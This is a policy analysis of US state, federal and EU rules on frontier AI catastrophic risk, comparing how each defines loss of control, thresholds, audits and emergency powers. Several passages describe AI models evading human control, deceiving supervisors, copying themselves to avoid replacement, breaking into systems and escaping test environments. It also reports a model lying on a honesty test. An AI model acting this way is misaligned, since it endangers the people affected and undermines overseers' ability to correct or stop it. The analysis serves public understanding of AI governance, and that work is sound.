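OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and covers four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI also wrote the document to satisfy the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so California's clause is not the only reason it covers loss of control. OpenAI still bases its risk management on an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

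Both companies treat control as its own category of risk, separate from weapons and hacking. Neither had dismissed the risk as science fiction, but the clause made them describe their approach to it in a public document. The attorney general can enforce that document because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework.

A rule like this penalizes precise promises. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an example from August 2025, before the law existed. Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework promising not to release any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe to be true. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and explained that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Model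 Republic replied that the danger of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do. Under SB 53, breaking such a promise could lead to a fine. A company could protect itself by writing a vaguer promise, or by changing the old one and publishing a justification within 30 days.

The first public accusation under the law was of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that a disputed statement in the model's safety report only clarified ambiguous wording in its Preparedness Framework. State officials would neither confirm nor deny that they were investigating. If companies' own readings of their ambiguous wording prevail in such disputes, the duty to follow a framework will do little to constrain them.

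Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) accepted the law's choice of harms, which it summarized as CBRN attacks, autonomous crime and loss of control, but objected that "mere transparency is insufficient". By August 2026 OpenAI was also arguing that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

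## New York and Illinois: one definition spreads

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, while California was still amending SB 53. The RAISE Act kept SB 1047's term "critical harm" and much of its structure. By July 2026, New York had replaced that definition with California's newer one, and Illinois had copied California's as well. Three large states now define an AI catastrophe in almost the same words.

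### New York's first definition

The text that passed is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, through one of two pathways:

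- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon;
- conduct by a model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime requiring at least gross negligence if a human had committed it.

New York's drafters left out SB 1047's cyberattack item and its catch-all clause. An unprompted attack by a model on a power station would still have met the definition, because hacking is a crime. As under SB 53, an attack directed by a gang probably would not have.

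The sponsor's announcement on the New York State Senate's website warned of catastrophic risks from AI "in the wrong hands". But the definition made it harder to blame a developer for human misuse than for a model's own crimes. Harm by "an intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm with a different design or better security or safety protocols.

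Suppose a cult uses a model to fill the gaps in its recipe for a nerve agent and kills 150 people. If the model supplied steps the cult could not work out, releasing it was a substantial factor in the deaths. If a cheap filter would have blocked the answers, the developer could have prevented the attack. Foreseeability is harder to show. A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that somebody will ask about nerve agents, but it could plausibly argue that a mass poisoning was never a *probable* consequence of releasing a chatbot. That argument would have helped much less under SB 1047, which required only that the model had caused or materially enabled the harm.

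The test is defensible. Courts ask similar questions in ordinary injury cases before holding a company liable for a stranger's crime, and the test partly addresses Andrew Ng's complaint that SB 1047 blamed developers for what other people do with their products. It also partly made up for the June text's lack of an exclusion for public information, because the model was probably not a substantial factor if the cult could have found the same steps in a library.

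Evading control was not a pathway, but it was part of the testing duty. Developers had to describe how they checked whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. They also had 72 hours to report the escape of a model's weights, behavior that no user had requested, or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. As under SB 1047, they had to report such events even if nobody had been hurt.

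The RAISE Act also prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

### What the amendment changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to change it. Her signing memo, reprinted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, called the changes "certain clarifications". The bill that followed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article and replaced it. Hochul signed that bill on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

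| | June 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main term | "Critical harm" | "Catastrophic risk" |
| Casualties | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Causal link | "Caused or materially enabled", plus the test for human actors | "Materially contribute" |
| Crimes by an unsupervised model | Any crime requiring at least gross negligence | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
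| Evading control | Something to test for | A pathway |
| Model that poses an unreasonable risk | Deployment prohibited | No prohibition |
| Escape that hurts nobody | Report if it shows a higher risk | Report only if deception of the developer shows a materially higher risk |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The amended RAISE Act is weaker in most respects. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the amendment as bringing New York closer to California and notes that the two laws now share a definition of catastrophic risk. That definition includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the pathways to catastrophe, which New York's earlier, tougher bill did not.

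In the earlier example, a model at a water treatment plant sends false readings to the engineers supervising it. If 120 people died as a result, this probably would not have been a critical harm under the June text, because people were supervising the model. The amended definition covers the risk of such an event, as SB 53 does.

Hochul's memo mentions standardized safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office, but not loss of control. The control clause probably came to New York in a package that legislators adopted for uniformity.

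The amendment also removed much of the June text's coverage of loss of control by adopting California's narrower list of reportable incidents. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, while California allows 15 days.

Some of this may change, because the new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, and the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. A rule on near misses would be the obvious addition, although the act's example is follow-up information about incidents that already qualify.

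The two versions have confused even specialists. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gave New York a 100-person threshold in July 2026. Wiley's alert adds a condition to the control pathway, that the evasion must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the bill applies that condition only to incidents of deception. In the control pathway it would be circular, since a catastrophic risk would exist only if catastrophic risk had already increased.

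### Illinois copies the definition

Illinois moved much faster. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on May 11, 2026, to a bill that had been dormant for a year. Ten days later the Senate passed the amended bill 52 to 5, and on May 27 the House passed it 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, has the same thresholds, pathways and exclusions as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. Both New York and Illinois copied California's phrase "murder, assault, extortion, or theft", even though it doesn't fully match their own criminal law. Ordinary theft is "larceny" in New York's penal law, and in Illinois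 hitting someone is battery, while assault means making them fear a blow. A court would probably read the words generously, but the clause could cover slightly different conduct in each state.

Illinois legislators also had to answer claims that the danger was imaginary. At the signing, Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said people had already seen the first "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). These are real harms, but neither is a good example of what the act covers. A shooting inspired by a chatbot fits none of the three pathways, and an attack on a utility fits only if nobody meaningfully supervised the model or if the model evaded control. Edly-Allen came closer to the control clause with a joke about teaching AI to fish,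 in which "it might just empty the whole river trying to figure out how".

Dougherty also reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, so the shared definition works as a national one for now.

### What the auditor checks

SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an outside firm, which neither California nor New York requires. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York first passed a similar requirement and then dropped it under industry pressure. But the text that passed in June 2025 has no audit clause, so legislators must have removed any such requirement before then.

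The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, and applies to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

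The audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. Suppose a company's framework classifies a model as dangerously able to evade control if it disables its own monitoring in at least 10 of 20 trials, and commits the company to extra supervision of any such model. The auditor would check that the company ran the trials, recorded them accurately, and added the supervision if a model succeeded 12 times. If a model succeeded 9 times, the company would not have to add supervision. The auditor could recommend better ways of complying, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether 10 was a sensible threshold.

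Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged this limit to Dougherty. He said a company could do everything it promises in its framework and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world". NYU Stern adds that some companies' promises are too vague to audit, such as a promise that they "may also solicit external expert input".

The definition of catastrophic risk affects the audit in two ways. A framework must describe the company's thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so if it doesn't mention models evading control, an auditor could report that as a deviation. The company might reply that no ability its models have to evade control could plausibly kill 50 people, and the auditor would have to decide whether to accept that. The same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic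 risk. An auditor must therefore compare a company's published statements about its models with its internal test results, which is as close as the audit comes to judging the danger itself.

Incident reporting is in a different section. The auditor must check that the framework covers identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and that the company follows it, but the act doesn't explicitly require the auditor to check whether the company reported every incident to the state. Oddly, SB 315 is stricter about a federal replacement, which developers can follow instead only if it requires outside audits of both their risk assessments and their incident reporting.

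TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That would be a strong objection to an audit of whether a model is safe, but it is weaker against one that mostly checks whether a company kept its own promises. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

### A definition used as a shield

A few months earlier, the two companies had disagreed about another Illinois bill, Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Its definition of critical harm closely follows New York's of June 2025, with the same thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion and the same two pathways. But SB 3444 uses the definition to protect developers. A developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and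 followed it before release, and published a report on the model.

A wider definition would have given developers more immunity under SB 3444, whereas in a law that imposes duties it gives them more to prevent. Suppose a developer carelessly released a model that helped a terrorist make a chemical weapon. If 90 people died or suffered serious injuries, and the damage was below $1 billion, their families could sue for negligence. If the number were 110, a developer that had published its documents and followed its protocol would be immune unless the families could prove recklessness or intent.

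SB 3444 would also have reversed the two sides' arguments in court. Under a law like the RAISE Act, a developer wants to show that people were supervising its model and that the model did nothing criminal. Under SB 3444, it would have wanted to prove that the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime. A developer could have escaped liability by showing that it had built a rogue AI, while the victims argued that a person had been in control.

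Small changes to New York's wording also widened the immunity. The bill counted crimes of ordinary negligence, where New York had required gross negligence. It left out New York's test for human actors, which would have required a developer to prove that a terrorist's attack was foreseeable and preventable to become immune from lawsuits over it. But the bill did not cover harm caused by a model evading control, so a disaster like the one at the water plant would probably have left the developer open to ordinary lawsuits.

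The conditions for immunity were easy to meet. A developer that already had a similar safety protocol could replace the required documents with either a promise to follow the European Union's safety rules or a testing agreement with a federal agency. A developer could also skip the documents if it expected a new model not to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that an OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill as reducing serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter legally when its activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro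 University called the approach "pretty indefensible".

The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 federal law, is a precedent for limiting liability in a catastrophe. It caps what nuclear plant operators owe after an accident, but requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a pool that compensates victims. SB 3444 had no insurance requirement and no fund.

The bill went to a Senate committee on February 18, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), and experts told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass. Cunningham became a co-sponsor of SB 315 in late May. SB 315 requires more disclosure than his bill did and offers no immunity in return. Its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so disaster victims can still sue.

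## The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft: the threshold as a limit on government power

California congressman Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal frontier AI bill, on July 23, 2026. It adopts the definition of catastrophe that California, New York and Illinois share, which includes harm caused by a model that evades human control. In the state laws, the threshold of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage mainly determines which risks a company has to plan for. The federal bill would also use it to determine when the government can shut a model down.

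When explaining her support for the bill, co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). She was evidently referring to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. After Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins, Trahan asked for hearings and said "We can't run AI safety on the honor system", CFO Dive reported.

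The bill may not pass. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said in September that only a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing, had a chance of passing before 2027.

### What the bill changes in the state definition

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's thresholds, its single-incident rule and its exclusions. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, all current American bills set their thresholds at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage.

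The most useful change adds cyber weapons to the weapons pathway. This would cover attacks that criminals direct themselves using a model, which SB 53 left out, because a model's help in developing or releasing a cyber weapon would count whether a human or the model was directing the attack. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". Malware written to disable a power station surely qualifies, but a list of the station's unpatched software might not.

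The bill also replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available", so even ordinary advice could count if the attacker couldn't get it elsewhere and it contributed materially to the disaster. But a developer could argue that help is publicly available if a rival's chatbot gives it to anyone who asks. Unlike the bill's exclusion for public information, the new phrase doesn't rule out other foundation models as a source. If a court accepted the argument, the definition would cover less as dangerous models became more common.

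The bill would require many more incident reports than SB 53 does. Developers would have to report "loss of control" of a frontier model and unauthorized access to its weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would have 72 hours to report after having reason to believe an incident occurred, or 24 hours to tell the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Any frontier developer could be fined up to $1 million a day, while California fines only the larger ones for failing to report.

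The bill defines 22 terms, but "loss of control" is not one of them. A model that ignores a stop command for ten minutes might or might not qualify, and the bill does not expressly let officials settle the question by regulation. A cautious company would probably report too much, which is better than reporting too little, although the office that reads the reports may be small. The bill creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in one line of its definitions. A LessWrong forum post criticizes this in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

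The federal duties would replace the state ones, and states could no longer impose new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The largest developers would also need a federally licensed outside evaluator. This applies to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It would thus judge whether a company's promises are good enough, while the Illinois audit mostly checks whether the company kept them.

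Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The bill prescribes no formula, but some invented numbers show how the test could work. An evaluator expects a model to bring $30 billion of benefits in a year, and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will help somebody kill 5,000 people. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly what federal agencies assume, the expected loss is:

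0.001 × 5,000 × $10 million = $50 million

The model passes easily. Now suppose a $1 million filter would halve the chance of the attack, preventing an expected loss of $25 million. A developer taking reasonable care, as SB 1047 required, would install it. Under the federal test, which allows more risk when a model is more useful, the evaluator could call the company's mitigation acceptable without the filter because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

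Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who takes the risk of a drug also gets the benefit. Most victims of an engineered epidemic would not be customers of the AI company.

The test works very differently for loss of control that causes human extinction, which counts because the definition has a minimum number of casualties but no maximum. If the evaluator estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that a model will kill all eight billion people, the expected loss is 80,000 lives, or $800 billion, and the model fails. At 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $8 billion and the model passes. Nobody can measure the difference between these probabilities, so the result would depend on how seriously the evaluator took the scenario that critics of SB 1047 called science fiction.

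A developer that failed the test would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the evaluator's recommendations. The evaluator would then give an opinion on that response, and the developer would have to publish a summary of the assessment and a redacted copy. The bill sets penalties for not hiring an evaluator and for misleading the government, but none for failing the test. The evaluator has a reason to be strict, because it can lose its license if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard.

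The bill would, however, give the evaluator immunity from claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk materializes, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. A careless evaluator would therefore be safer from lawsuits after a large disaster than after a small one, as careless developers would have been under Illinois's SB 3444.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An evaluator that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can also act alone. The procedure has these steps:

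1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order.
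3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order, with written findings, before then.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear constitutional claims. Once the order was final, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The model would normally stay suspended in the meantime. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

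The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself defined as a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster, so, read literally, it is "present" if the risk exists today, even if the disaster is years away. A model that could help a terrorist make a weapon would qualify before any terrorist had tried. Developers would argue that this reading leaves "imminent" with no meaning, and a judge would have to decide.

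An order would also be of little use once a model had escaped the machines its developer controls, because the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. A hosting company that unknowingly rented servers to an escaped copy would not be bound.

The threshold also limits the government because emergency orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who expected 60 deaths would have to follow the emergency-order procedure, while one who expected 30 could not use it but could use any other applicable law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, considers it a strength that the Commerce Department would intervene only at this point and otherwise leave the work to specialists.

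*Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, but that the government could act only on large events.

### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, before Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government authority, "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress", to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. The authority would apply when there was a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommended defining such risk in line with SB 53.

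On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company confirmed this the same day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

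Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and exceeded the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California's law. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department could not issue an order itself but would have to convince a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

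| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threshold determines | Which risks a developer must plan for | The same, and when Commerce can suspend a model | When a court can block a model |
| Timing of the risk | Foreseeable | "Present or impending", for a suspension | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Who judges whether the risk is large enough | The developer | The Secretary of Commerce, for a suspension | A federal judge |
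| During a dispute | No power to block | The model stays suspended | The model stays available until the court acts |

Safety advocates attacked the draft within hours. In the Transformer article *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reported that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had promoted SB 1047, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking the model. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

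Hashim also objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators. The draft would also override many state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security, models breaking containment and AI that automates AI research.

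The threshold drew the simplest criticism. Wilkins (2026) covered the draft under a headline saying that Anthropic was secretly lobbying to let the government shut down a model only if the model was about to kill more than 50 people. The headline leaves out the serious injuries and the $1 billion, but it fairly shows how the public sees a casualty figure that limits a government's power to act. The same figure had been in California law since January and had caused much less outrage.

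### The reply and the change of function

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a post. The AI blogger Mowshowitz reprints much of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino wrote that the threshold came directly from California law and would neither absolve companies of liability nor restrict the government's other tools. He conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He said the company would also revise its language on overriding state laws, and he wanted it to be clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators.

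He said Anthropic wanted a court to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as courts can act quickly on urgent workplace dangers. He argued that the power was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it could not be so high that nobody ever did.

Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. Even in workplace cases, he pointed out, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the company. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. The government had in effect already done this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, he wrote, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". He thought the complaints about the threshold were valid, and had been when it appeared only in state law.

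That last point goes too far, because the threshold has a different effect in the two kinds of law. Under SB 53, a developer asks whether its model might plausibly contribute to 51 casualties. If it wrongly answers yes, it writes a few unnecessary pages and perhaps runs unnecessary tests. In Anthropic's draft, the government has to prove the forecast to a judge, and if the judge wrongly agrees, users lose the product. When the forecast is in doubt, a careful company would therefore include the risk in its safety framework, while a careful judge would refuse the order. Cimino was right that the numbers were the same, but a threshold low enough for planning can be too high for the government to meet in an emergency.

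The government would also know less about an unreleased model than the company it was trying to stop. The developer holds most of the evidence, and Mowshowitz observed that the government's only source inside the company would probably be an evaluator the developer had chosen.

The advantage of a high threshold is that it makes the power harder to abuse. Hashim described the draft as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. But an official acting in bad faith can forecast 60 deaths as easily as 40, so the threshold mostly restrains honest officials. The draft already gave a judge a role, which is better protection against dishonest ones.

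### A model just below the line

Suppose businesses use a newly released model as an office assistant. When it lacks a password, it sometimes breaks into the system, and it has twice shut down a hospital's computers this way. The developer has tried and failed to train out this behavior, but won't withdraw the model because millions of people rely on it. Commerce Department analysts expect a larger outage at a chain of hospitals within a week. Their best estimate is 10 deaths, 30 serious injuries and $800 million in damage.

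Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer should already have reported the break-ins if they amounted to a loss of control, so the government would probably know about the problem. But the evaluator's test might not help, because it weighs a model's benefits only against *catastrophic* risk. If the evaluator considers the outage too small to be catastrophic, the 40 casualties would be left out of the weighing, and the model could pass.

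The Secretary could still act, since the analysts' figure is only an estimate. The threshold is much less precise than it looks, because the Secretary both applies it and makes the forecast. Given a one-in-five chance that more than 50 people would be killed or seriously injured, the Secretary could call the risk foreseeable and material and suspend the model the same day. An ordinary challenge could not reach a court until a final order was issued.

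Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would take the same estimate to a judge who would not have to defer to its analysts. The developer's experts might put the chance at one in fifty, and the judge would have to consider the millions of users who would lose the product. The judge could still grant the order, but protecting the hospitals would depend on Commerce winning an argument about statistics within a week.

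If Commerce lost, the injured and the families of the dead could sue the developer afterwards, as Cimino said. Suppose the outage killed or seriously injured 40 people, and another outage the following week killed or seriously injured 30. Under the single-incident rule in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, these would probably count as separate incidents, so neither would be a catastrophe.

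## Texts that name loss of control directly

A casualty threshold makes little sense for a danger that may hurt nobody until it is too late to correct. Three texts from 2025 and 2026 have no such threshold and deal with loss of control by name or in very similar terms. One is a European code of practice that companies can choose to sign. The other two are bills in Congress. One would have the government test advanced models, and the other would ban many of them.

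### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code explaining what this means in practice, which appeared in July 2025. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter, the code is voluntary but offers a way to comply with the Act's binding obligations. Developers that do not sign it must still comply by other means.

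According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offense, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources of this risk include deception, self-replication, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and AI that creates or improves other AI by itself.

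The definition depends more on what people can no longer do than on what the model does. It therefore covers a model that nobody can stop because the off switch has failed. SB 53 may not cover that case, because it uses the word "evading".

A signatory has to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from the Dutch AI policy organization ALLAI, explains that the developer goes through the whole process for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. Suppose a company tells a model during testing that a newer version will replace it, and in 4 of 200 trials the model tries to copy itself to an outside server. The company has to estimate how likely and how harmful this would be in real use, and decide whether the risk is acceptable under its framework. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and reassess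 the model until the risk is acceptable. Under SB 53, the company would need to plan for this behavior only if it could foreseeably contribute to a disaster above the law's harm threshold.

The European assessment has no casualty or dollar threshold. The AI Act describes systemic risk by a model's reach and its foreseeable effects on things like public health, safety and fundamental rights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shortens this to "large-scale harm" in its example of a developer's framework, *Safety Security Framework* (2025). Severity still matters, but the developer largely decides how much risk is too much, so another company could accept the model that copied itself in 2 percent of trials. The code limits this freedom a little, since signatories will often have to use "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

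The code's reporting rules also cover some escapes. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model copying out its own weights, and ten days to report a death. To avoid reporting a short and harmless escape, a developer would have to argue that it was not "serious".

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their bill on September 29, 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

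- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without authorization;
- operates beyond the scope they intended;
- pursues goals different from the ones they intended;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

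This definition is very broad. Suppose a furniture shop instructs its customer service chatbot never to offer discounts, and the chatbot takes 10 percent off a sofa for an angry customer. The chatbot has behaved contrary to its instructions and deviated from its operator's rules, so on a literal reading this is a loss-of-control scenario. A lawyer could argue for a narrower reading, because the word "otherwise" in the last item suggests that the six items before it also describe behavior harmful to humanity. But those items contain no such condition, so the argument might fail.

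The definition would mainly affect what the government tests for. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program to measure how likely an advanced AI system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". Besides loss of control, the term covers critical infrastructure threats, possible weaponization by an adversary, and "scheming", which means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding abilities. It also covers attempts, so a model's failed attempt to disable its off switch would count.

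Testers under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have to use attacks at least as strong as those people are expected to use in the real world to get around a model's safety rules. Where feasible, the program would include outside assessors and blind evaluations. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not exclude deception that a developer provokes in a test, which is sensible for a testing program. Developers would have to hand over source code, training data and model weights on request.

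A developer could not release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless it participated in the program, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. But a bad test result would have no consequences under the bill. A developer whose model disabled its off switch in every trial would get a report identifying the risk and could then release the model. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so if "participate" means waiting for the report, a slow department could delay a release for months.

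The bill includes loss of control in its definition of artificial superintelligence. To qualify, a system must have, or be easy to modify to have, all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and it may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. The bill does not ban such a system, but if one seemed likely to arise, the department would propose ways for the government to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization".

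The stated purpose of the testing is to give Congress empirical data. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight based on the test results, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Zoe Lofgren and Gavin Newsom had both objected in 2024 that SB 1047 lacked evidence. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the government collect the evidence first, which answers that objection better than replacing rogue AI with biological weapons in the definition of catastrophe.

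### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to stop people "building machines humans cannot control". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement also mentioned the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face.

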